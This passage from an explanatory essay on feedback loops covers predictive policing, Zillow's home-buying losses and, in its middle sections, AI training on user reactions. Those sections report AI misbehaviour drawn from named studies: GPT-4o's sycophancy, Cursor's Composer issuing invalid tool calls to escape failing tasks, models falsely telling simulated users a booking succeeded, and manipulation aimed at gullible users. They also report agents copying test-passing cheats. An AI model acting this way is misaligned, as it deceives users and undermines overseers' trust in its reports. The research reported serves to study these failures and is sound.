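In the urn model, this defence works fairly well. When Ensign and colleagues gave residents' reports and officers' discoveries equal weight, the urn still settled on the wrong split, but their equations put the busier Oakland area at about 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. That is an error, though hardly a runaway. (Their simulation of PredPol itself was less reassuring, and seemed to remain prone to runaway feedback even with many reported crimes.)

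But the model assumes that residents everywhere report the same share of crimes. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, dropped that assumption in a simulation based on survey data from Bogotá. The software, trained only on victims' reports, shifted its predicted hot spots from high-crime districts where people seldom call the police to districts where they call more often. Patrols don't affect reports in this simulation, so the error doesn't reinforce itself, but real patrols might affect them. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) cites a study of New York in which heavier use of force by police led residents to call the city's 311 line less.

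PredPol told police forces to leave drug offences out of their data, but they didn't always do so. The Markup analysed 5.9 million of the company's predictions for 38 US jurisdictions and found some that forecast drug crime, including nearly 9,600 for Piscataway, New Jersey.

PredPol's founders also had evidence from a field trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department. Officers received a daily map of 20 boxes to patrol, and a random draw determined whether the software or a human analyst had chosen them. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the racial make-up of the people arrested between software days and analyst days. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled on software days, but those boxes also had more crime, and arrests per crime were the same or lower.

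This is decent evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts in the short run. It can't show that either method was fair, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison is also a poor test for a feedback loop, because the two methods alternated from day to day in the same divisions. If patrols were gradually distorting the records, both methods would have been affected.

A better defence is that patrols prevent crime. If so, more patrols should reduce crime and lower the forecast, and the loop corrects itself. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, tested this in a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019, the police added two types of burglary to the crimes behind the forecasts, which changed the boxes officers saw. The software kept computing the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could compare boxes officers had orders to patrol with similar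 ones they no longer saw. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 boxes. There was weaker evidence that they increased recorded traffic incidents, and they widened racial disparities in some kinds of arrest.

More patrols can raise or lower the crime counts that guide later patrols, depending on the type of crime. Patrols deter burglars, and victims report burglaries whether or not police are nearby, so the burglary count falls. Traffic offences are mostly recorded when an officer stops somebody, so their count can rise.

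None of these studies observed a runaway loop in a real city. One possible reason is that officers often ignored the software, and predictions that nobody follows can't distort the crime records. In Plainfield, New Jersey, officers visited 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and officials told The Markup that even those visits were coincidental. Of the other 23,631 predictions, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime.

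Going back to older methods wouldn't remove the feedback loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used real crime records to simulate 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. It compared PredPol with hot spots policing, in which a force maps where recent crimes cluster, across eight scenarios. Both methods produced feedback, though PredPol was the most accurate in seven scenarios and had the smallest gap in patrols between Black and White neighbourhoods in five. As in the urn, the results depended on how much past data was used. Hot spots maps based on one month of crimes had the fastest-changing racial gap in five scenarios, while maps based on a year of crimes had the slowest in four. In some scenarios the extra patrols went to White neighbourhoods, so which group the loop harms depends on the city and its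 records.

### What became of the software

Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and that year Santa Cruz, where the company was founded, became the first US city to ban predictive policing. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and shut down at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells other police technology, hired Geolitica's engineers and took over its customers, but told The Markup that it had bought none of the crime-prediction code.

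*What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a review by the R Street Institute, a think tank, reports that standalone products had largely receded by July 2026 and that forecasting had moved into larger packages with names like "data fusion". The review also found little rigorous evidence that the commercial tools reduce crime. A randomised trial of a police department's own model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in crime. The most favourable PredPol study had several authors with a financial stake in the company.

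Police elsewhere still buy these systems. *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (2026) names Argentina and Germany, and Butt's *Illusion of AI neutrality* (2026) describes continued use in Canada without formal, government-led audits. The users are hard to count because people often avoid the term "predictive policing" even for tools that fit it, as speakers noted in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024).

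Since February 2025, the European Union has banned systems that predict criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. In September 2026, Techdirt relayed a 404 Media report that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and pass tips to local police, who stop drivers not suspected of any specific crime. If those units learn from the results of these stops, they have the same problem as the force with two districts, because searches provide no information about the drivers police let pass.

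### The cost of looking elsewhere

Collecting more data under the same patrol policy wouldn't help the force in the table, because the policy determines which data exist and the new data would repeat the error. By month 49 the force has recorded thousands of crimes, but its picture of the two districts is far worse than it was in month 2. A trader who gives up a profitable strategy after a few early losses has the same problem, and never finds out that the strategy would have recovered.

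Reweighting can correct the error as long as every district still gets some patrols. If a district gets none, it produces no discoveries to reweight, and the force has to explore by sending some patrols where the model wouldn't. This can take years, because officers need about 7,500 visits to each district to tell a rate of 10% from one of 11% with reasonable confidence. If the force set aside 100 of its 1,000 monthly patrols for random visits and learned only from those, collecting enough data would take more than 12 years. If it kept both districts well covered and reweighted the discoveries from all its patrols, collecting enough data would take about 15 months.

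## GPT-4o and Cursor: assistants trained on their users' reactions

Police software shapes its data through where it sends officers, but a chat assistant can do so more directly, by influencing the person who rates it. Users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, accept or reject a suggestion, or send an annoyed follow-up. A developer can turn each of these reactions into a numerical reward. In reinforcement learning, the model tries different responses, and training makes the ones that earn more reward more likely.

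### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering people, it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger. ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

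OpenAI retrained GPT-4o between releases, so the model wasn't learning from users while it served them. OpenAI had released five major updates since the model's launch in May 2024. For each update, it trained the model to imitate good answers, then applied reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. The update also changed the model's use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and gave no figure for how much of the problem came from the ratings.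 In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), OpenAI had blamed only too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on fixed sets of prompts and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of other users. The model did well in both. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns.

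The A/B test was unlikely to reveal this problem because OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just trained the model to improve. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model does well in both training and the test.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let some users try new versions early. It also said it would block a release over behaviour or personality problems even if the A/B results looked good. These promises were voluntary, unlike the change-control rules that some regulators impose on systems that keep learning.

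Users' reactions to ChatGPT's earlier answers helped train the April version. If OpenAI had kept that version, reactions to its more flattering answers could have trained the next one. OpenAI withdrew it within days, so the public saw only one round of this feedback loop, and nobody knows whether the sycophancy would have grown or levelled off.

User ratings may not be the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) examined three families of open models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. It concluded that sycophancy arises mostly in the early stages, when a model learns from general text and then from sample answers, before any training on people's preferences. That is compatible with OpenAI's account, in which the ratings probably amplified the shift. Sycophancy also persists. In May 2026, the programmer Simon Willison quoted figures from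 Anthropic on conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

### Cursor's models learn from live use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains models on live reactions several times a day. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (September 2025), explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, then

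expected reward from showing it = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's length and of jumps to other parts of the code.

The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version give a biased estimate of how to improve the new one. Cursor therefore releases a version, collects reactions, updates the weights and releases the next version. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours, at a time when most other developers released a new model every few months. Users can't react to a suggestion that the model withholds, so the method relies on some randomness in which suggestions the model shows.

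The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions per request as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

By March 2026, Cursor was training its coding agent, Composer, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs its own tests on the new version and releases it if they show no significant decline. In an A/B test, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

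Composer also learned reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose. To read a file or run a command, Composer has to issue a tool call in the right format. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1. Attempting a task with a 30% chance of success then earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so Composer does better by issuing an invalid call, which gets the example discarded and has the same effect as a reward of 0. Unlike the zero reward that Tab's designers chose for staying silent, this zero was an accident. Cursor fixed it by counting invalid calls as failures.

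In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and the model learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Some of those questions are useful. But a quirk in the reward meant that asking more of them never began to lower it. Without a fix, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor's staff noticed the trend and changed the reward.

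### When reactions are a good guide

Jackson and colleagues admit that training on live use gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but argue that it also makes the hacking easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, whereas real programmers have work to finish and notice when it goes badly. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition, but that condition is in doubt. The people who tried the new GPT-4o seemed to like it, and in the case of the clarifying questions, it was Cursor's monitoring that caught the problem.

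A better argument for user feedback is that the alternatives also have flaws. Developers often train a separate reward model to predict what people would like, but the model trained with it can learn to exploit its mistakes. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two approaches in a live test of a video recommender. Training on users' actual behaviour raised watch time by 0.61%, against 0.54% with a reward model, though watch time doesn't measure whether people were glad they watched.

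Meta measured the downsides of training a chatbot to please its users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained versions of a chat model partly to earn "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users can attach to a reply. Only about one reply in 1,000 gets a heart, so they trained a reward model to predict hearts, then combined its predictions with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They tested three versions on real users, each with at least a million prompts.

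| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The version with the highest weight on predicted hearts began saying goodbye to people who weren't leaving, sometimes turn after turn. It got about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100, which seems too small a gain to justify a 16% drop in helpfulness. The version with the middle weight gained about a third as many extra hearts, lost a quarter as much helpfulness, and didn't repeat its goodbyes. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness.

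Developers have good reason to use feedback, particularly when users can see the result before they react. A programmer soon finds out whether the code works, but someone who asks for advice about a marriage may rate the answer months before its consequences are clear. A week-long A/B test will also end too soon to measure those consequences.

### Singling out susceptible users

An average rating can also hide serious harm to a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they used the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as examples to follow and the lowest-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid.

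In one setting, the assistant tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and gave low ratings when they heard about it, so the model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. In another, users with problems such as gambling or drug use wanted a therapy chatbot to approve of their behavior, and the model learned to encourage them.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that they rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model could read a short profile of each user, which suggested that the user was either gullible or independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else proper advice. This earned more reward than treating all users the same way, because only the gameable users rewarded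 such encouragement.

In a harder version, gameable and other users opened with identical profiles and messages, and the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. A model that can't be sure faces the same kind of calculation as Tab. If a harmful reply gains G with a gameable user and loses L with anybody else, it pays on average when

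p × G > (1 − p) × L

where p is the probability that this user is gameable.

Adding standard safety examples did little to prevent the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting the assistant stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed nothing unusual, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from those before training. These results show that targeting can arise, but they are weak evidence of how common it is, because the users were simulated and some of the settings were contrived.

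Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) later reproduced the targeting and also tested what happens without it. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, they trained another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with simulated users and varied the share who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were to blame. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

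Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. Training without validation-seekers left this figure almost unchanged, but each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised it by 3 to 4 points. The model couldn't identify who wanted validation, so it became more lenient with everyone. It could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't about as well as before, but it cleared both groups more often. Asking the model to tell them if they were wrong barely helped at-fault posters. The share it cleared rose by 11 points among those who asked and 13 points among those who didn't.

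When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model mostly targeted its flattery instead. It judged at least 96% of posters who said they wanted validation to be not at fault, whatever they had done, and was stricter than before with other at-fault posters. Hiding users' traits from a model may therefore spare the few who would otherwise be targeted, but it doesn't remove the incentive to flatter. Standard benchmarks missed the change here too. The users were again simulated, although five of six usable models that other developers had trained for empathy were also more lenient than their base models towards at-fault posters who asked for honesty.

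### Escalation without retraining

A model whose weights never change can enter a similar loop if it reads the results of its earlier outputs. In a 2024 experiment by Alexander Pan and others, a language model repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement from simulated readers, and the tweets became more toxic. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking because the model learns only from the text in its context.

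In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a separate team, Pan, He and colleagues, used GPT-3.5 as both the author and the judge of college application essays. The judge scored each essay and suggested improvements, the author rewrote it, and this cycle was repeated five times. Human graders scored the same essays by the same criteria. The judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round.

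A fresh copy of the judge that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so the problem came from the shared history and not just from using a language model as a judge. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. GPT-4 had a milder form of the problem. Newer models still have it. *COBALT* (2026) reports many cases in which recent models rewrote their code to satisfy incorrect test results.

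If a model remembers what it did before, cheating once can become a habit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played ten games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with memory of the earlier games and a way to find the hidden answer. Two models never cheated. The other three often took several games to discover how, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again.

### Cheating passed between agents

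An agent can also pick up a habit from other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, all using released models with fixed weights. Each agent got a programming problem and a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, but its instructions forbade writing code specially to pass that test.

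When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and gave them a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code in the record "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
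|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna cheated 44% of the time with no cheat in view, probably because a sentence in the team instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid warns that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than GPT-5.5 did.

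Agents that see an accepted cheat learn how it works and that it is allowed. Rejecting the cheat shows them that it isn't allowed, but they can still see how it works. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them in the record cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the cheat was accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

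Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some agents cheated before any neighbour had, so copying wasn't the only cause. In a separate test, seeing six honest teammates fail raised the cheating rate from 0% to 14%. Herding among traders can also have causes other than copying.

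These experiments covered one kind of task, mostly used one model, and in most cases started with a cheat that Vaid had planted. How often agents cheated also depended heavily on what they could still read. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Clearing the context therefore removed most of the effect. Clearing it wouldn't work if a developer trained the next model on the team's accepted code, and Vaid leaves open whether the cheating would then last.

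## Zillow Offers: buying from sellers who know more

A company that bids for people's homes learns from which offers they accept. Sellers have most reason to accept when the company has offered too much, so its mistakes help determine which homes it buys. The American property website Zillow ran such a business from 2018 to 2021. The business lost about $880 million in its final year, according to The Real Deal (2022).

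### From cash offer to closure

Zillow Offers made cash offers to homeowners, repaired the homes it bought and relisted them. Such companies are called iBuyers, short for instant buyers. Sellers avoided months of viewings, and Zillow hoped to earn a small margin on a large number of homes. Fortune (2022) reports that Zillow targeted homes priced between $200,000 and $400,000. It bought one for $350,000, relisted it almost immediately for $366,000, and sold it after three months for $329,000.

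On Zillow's third-quarter 2021 earnings call, chief executive Rich Barton said the company had aimed to act as a market maker, not to bet on house prices. Zillow therefore had to forecast prices three to six months ahead, accurately enough to keep its average result within 2% of breaking even. It had tested this plan on historical data, which can't show how sellers will respond to a new buyer's offers.

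In early 2021, house prices rose faster than Zillow's models forecast. Chief financial officer Allen Parker said the company decided to buy homes faster after a good first quarter. It made 5.76% on the average home in the second quarter. In the third quarter, it bought 9,680 homes but sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). In October, it stopped signing new purchase contracts. The company blamed a backlog of renovations and "operational capacity constraints", according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021).

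On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce, or roughly 2,000 jobs. It wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home it bought in the third quarter, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million, mainly on homes it had already agreed to buy. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), it was also offering about 7,000 homes to institutional investors for roughly $2.8 billion.

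Barton mainly blamed the forecasts. "Our observed error rate has been far more volatile than we thought possible," he said, as quoted by Inman (2021). Zillow expected to lose 5% to 7% on the average home in the fourth quarter. Barton also said that the business would have to grow much larger to offer competitive prices, and that a similar error at that size could put the whole company at risk. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer had accepted it.

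The losses were smaller than Zillow had feared. In February 2022 it still held more than 8,500 homes, but The Real Deal reported that it was selling them faster than expected, at an average loss of about $25,000 each before interest.

### Why an accurate model still overpays

The low acceptance rate disappointed customers, but it also points to adverse selection. A pricing model uses a home's size, location and sales history, while the owner also knows about problems such as a damp basement or a noisy neighbour.

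Suppose a company's home-price estimates are right on average, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20,000. It offers each owner its estimate. The owners know what their homes are worth and accept only offers above that value.

1. Half of the estimates are too low. Those owners refuse, so the company never profits from its low estimates.
2. The other half are too high, and those owners accept.
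3. The average of the positive half of a bell curve is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. The company therefore overpays by about $16,000 on the average home it buys.

The model is unbiased across all homes but $16,000 too high on the ones the company ends up owning.

Even a very accurate model can have this problem. *Zillow's home-buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI* gives the median error of Zillow's public estimates as 1.9% for homes on the market. If the errors follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about 2.8%. If owners then accept only overestimates, the company would overpay by an average of 2.2%, which is more than the 2% margin of error in Zillow's plan. The real errors may well have been larger, because most of the homes Zillow bought weren't listed for sale and so had no asking price to guide the estimate.

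The company would still overpay if it subtracted its average overpayment from every offer. If it offers $16,000 less, the owners whose homes it had only slightly overvalued refuse. Those who accept have homes that it overvalued by more, and it overpays them by about $11,400. The correction changes the data used to calculate it, as in performative prediction.

In this example the company loses money however low it bids, because no owner accepts less than their home is worth. Real sellers accept less in return for speed and certainty. Suppose every owner would take up to $20,000 less than the home's true value for a quick sale. Before the costs of repairs, interest and resale, the company's results would be as follows.

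| Offer compared with estimate | Owners who accept | Average profit per home bought | Profit per 100 offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 lower | 31% | $7,200 | $221,000 |
| $20,000 lower | 50% | $4,000 | $202,000 |
| $10,000 lower | 69% | −$200 | −$13,000 |
| Equal | 84% | −$5,800 | −$484,000 |

Raising offers to win more business is expensive. If the company cuts its discount from $20,000 to $10,000, it buys 19 more homes per 100 offers and makes about $285,000 on them. But it also pays $10,000 more for each of the 50 homes it would have bought anyway, a total of $500,000.

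A rival bidder creates a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse, even if owners know no more about their homes than the bidders do. If two companies make unbiased offers with independent errors of the same size, and each owner takes the higher offer, the winner overpays by about $11,300 on average.

### When purchases become sales data

A company's purchases also become part of the public record of sales. If its model uses them to estimate home values, one overpayment raises the estimates for similar homes nearby.

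In the simple example where owners accept any offer above the true value, suppose the company makes a share w of local purchases and everyone else pays the true value. If the model adjusts its estimates by the average overpayment in the latest sales, then

next upward bias = w × company's average overpayment

The bias settles at about $1,700 with w = 10% and about $10,100 with w = 50%. At 50%, the company overpays by $20,200 on each home, instead of $16,000. If the company is the only buyer, the bias keeps growing. Resales at lower prices would correct the estimates, but they come months later. In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought more than three homes for every one it sold, so its purchases entered the records much faster than its resales.

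This loop probably contributed little to the failure of Zillow Offers, which made well under 1% of US home purchases even in that quarter. It could have mattered more in the cities and price ranges where Zillow concentrated its purchases. Fortune judged that Zillow had likely helped to bid up prices but was unlikely to have moved the national market alone. Zillow denied competing with ordinary buyers, pointing out that it resold homes quickly.

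### What economists found before the collapse

*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) identified adverse selection as a central problem for iBuyers a year before Zillow closed Zillow Offers. The study covers 2013 to 2018, when the business was still small. iBuyers resold homes quickly and earned a spread of about 5%. A simple formula based on a home's recorded features explained most of the variation in their prices, which suggests that they relied on algorithms.

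The iBuyers also avoided homes that were hard to price. They chose markets where homes sell easily and automated valuations are accurate. Matvos said on the *Indicator* podcast that they favoured places with standardised housing in a narrow price range, such as Phoenix, Atlanta and Las Vegas.

The researchers then built a mathematical model of the market and fitted it to these facts. In this model, a company could learn more about each home by inspecting it for longer, but sellers accept a lower price because the sale is fast. One of the researchers, writing for Columbia Business School, reports that a valuation error just above 5% of a home's value can attract enough problem homes to make the iBuyers' market share collapse. Profit in the table is similarly sensitive to valuation errors. At a discount of $20,000, it falls to zero if the standard deviation of the company's errors rises from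 $20,000 to about $25,000.

Buchak and colleagues also use the model to suggest why dealers are more common in the used-car market than in housing. Cars are more alike than homes, and they are easier to price and to move to where buyers want them. A home bought by an iBuyer also usually stands empty until it sells.

The 5% threshold comes from a fitted model, not from observing companies fail at different error rates. The data also end before the company's expansion, so they can't show how much of Zillow's loss was caused by adverse selection.

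### What went wrong in 2021

Adverse selection alone can't explain the timing. It should have hurt Zillow in every quarter, yet Zillow beat its own target in the spring.

A change in the housing market fits the timing better. Parker said the forecasts first lagged behind rising prices, and then the rate of increase slowed sharply. Zillow could lose money even though, as an analyst on the call noted, the main price indices were still rising. If it expected a $350,000 home to gain 8% in six months and the home gained only 3%, it could overpay by $17,500. Annual growth in the number of homes sold also fell, from 48% in May to about 3% for homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, according to Fortune (2021).

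Errors of this kind affect every home at once, so buying more homes doesn't average them out. Selection adds to the losses, because sellers accept more offers when the forecast is too high. Suppose a company's offers are $17,500 too low in one quarter and $17,500 too high in the next, and it buys 2,000 homes in the first and 8,000 in the second. It loses $105 million even though its forecasts are right on average over the two quarters.

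Zillow attributed the write-down to the prices it had paid for homes, so the renovation backlog can't be the main cause. The backlog did push some sales into the fourth quarter, and longer delays meant Zillow had to forecast prices further ahead. Barton said the company could have solved its operational problems, and even its forecasting problems in most markets, but he didn't think it could justify the capital needed to keep growing.

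Managers may also have deliberately raised offers. Parker confirmed that they chose to speed up purchases while the forecasts were lagging. Value the Markets' *Zillow share price down 20% as Q3 results disappoint* cites a Bloomberg report that Zillow adjusted its algorithms to make higher offers. If so, algorithm failure is at most part of the explanation, because the software was implementing a decision to win more homes.

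The most plausible account combines these causes. Zillow raised its offers to catch up with a fast-rising market and kept buying heavily as the rise slowed, and many sellers accepted because the offers were good. The public figures don't show how much of the overpayment came from the models and how much from the managers.

### Opendoor kept going

Zillow's rival Opendoor stayed in the business. By June 2026 it had accumulated losses of $5.4 billion, according to its *Q2 2026 Open House* (2026), but its recent results had improved. The contribution margin in the table is what Opendoor earned on homes after the direct costs of selling and holding them, as a share of revenue.

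| Quarter | Homes bought | Homes sold | Contribution margin | Homes on the market for over 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 1,757 | 4,299 | 4.4% | 36% |
| Q3 2025 | 1,169 | 2,568 | 2.2% | 51% |
| Q4 2025 | 1,706 | 1,978 | 1.0% | 33% |
| Q1 2026 | 2,474 | 1,921 | 4.4% | 10% |
| Q2 2026 | 4,378 | 2,339 | 5.8% | 9% |

In 2025 Opendoor was buying few homes. Its chief executive, Kaz Nejatian, told investors that slowing purchases to buy at a wide discount was a bad strategy, RISMedia reported. Adverse selection partly supports his view. If owners accept only offers above the true value, those who accept an offer $20,000 below the company's estimate have homes that it overvalued by $30,500 on average. A wide discount protects the company on each purchase, but leaves it with the homes whose value it estimates worst. Opendoor has since tried to resell faster and to expand its Cash Now,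 More Later product, which ties up less of its money in each home.

The improvement may not last. Margins cover only homes that have already sold, and in the second quarter of 2026 Opendoor bought nearly twice as many homes as it sold. Rapid buying also lowers the share of stale listings, because a newly bought home can't yet have spent 120 days on the market. Even with the better margin, Opendoor made a net loss of $162 million for the quarter after overheads and interest.

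The market can still turn quickly. Johansen reported in *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (2026) that Offerpad, a smaller rival, missed its revenue forecast for the third quarter of 2026 and cut purchases after mortgage rates rose. Opendoor's shares fell 13% the day after it filed its results for that quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Technologies (OPEN) Drops 13% After Q3 2026 Earnings Filing* (2026).

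### The same problem in a share market

Market makers in shares have long traded with customers who know more than they do. Glosten and Milgrom (1985), in *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, showed how a market maker should allow for this. The market maker posts a bid, at which it will buy, and an ask, at which it will sell. It can't tell customers who know what the share is worth from those who trade for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash.

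Suppose a share is worth either $90 or $110, with equal probability, and 20% of customers know which. The others buy or sell at random. If the share is worth $110, all the informed customers and half of the rest want to buy, which makes 60%. If it is worth $90, only 40% want to buy. A request to buy therefore raises the probability of the high value from 50% to 60%, and the dealer should ask

0.6 × $110 + 0.4 × $90 = $102

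By the same reasoning, it should bid $98. At an ask of $102, it loses $8 on 60% of its sales and gains $12 on the other 40%, so it breaks even. The $4 gap between the bid and the ask exists only because some customers are better informed. In this example, it equals the share of informed customers multiplied by the difference between the two possible values. If half of the customers were informed, the gap would be $10.

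The dealer sets each quote to the share's expected value given that someone accepts it. A company buying homes needs the same calculation. In the example where owners will give up $20,000 for a quick sale, the break-even offer is about $10,400 below the company's estimate. To find that figure, the company has to learn who accepts at each discount, not just estimate all homes more accurately. It could do this by varying its discounts at random and recording what the homes later sell for.

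A share dealer can also correct its mistakes faster than Zillow could. After a customer buys at $102, the dealer raises its quotes to $100 and about $103.85, and it learns more about the same share from each further trade. Das built a simulated dealer that tracks a changing value from its trades in *A Learning Market-Maker in the Glosten-Milgrom Model*. Zillow bought each home once and had to wait months for the resale price, and by then it had bought thousands more.

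## August 2007: many funds with the same strategy

A share dealer can learn something from every trade, but can't tell from prices how many other firms hold the same shares for the same reasons. In August 2007, some of the most successful hedge funds, which are private investment funds that often trade with borrowed money, lost heavily because they didn't know this. The funds in trouble were quantitative, meaning that they picked shares with computer models. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, cite press reports that some had lost between 5% and 30% by the middle of the month. A second paper with the same title (Khandani and Lo, 2008) reports that Highbridge's Statistical Opportunities Fund was down 18% for the month by 8 August, and that Goldman Sachs's Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30% in a week.

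The financial news that summer was about American mortgages, which these funds mostly didn't own. The US stock market rose on 7 and 8 August, when the funds' heavy losses began.

### A bet on differences between shares
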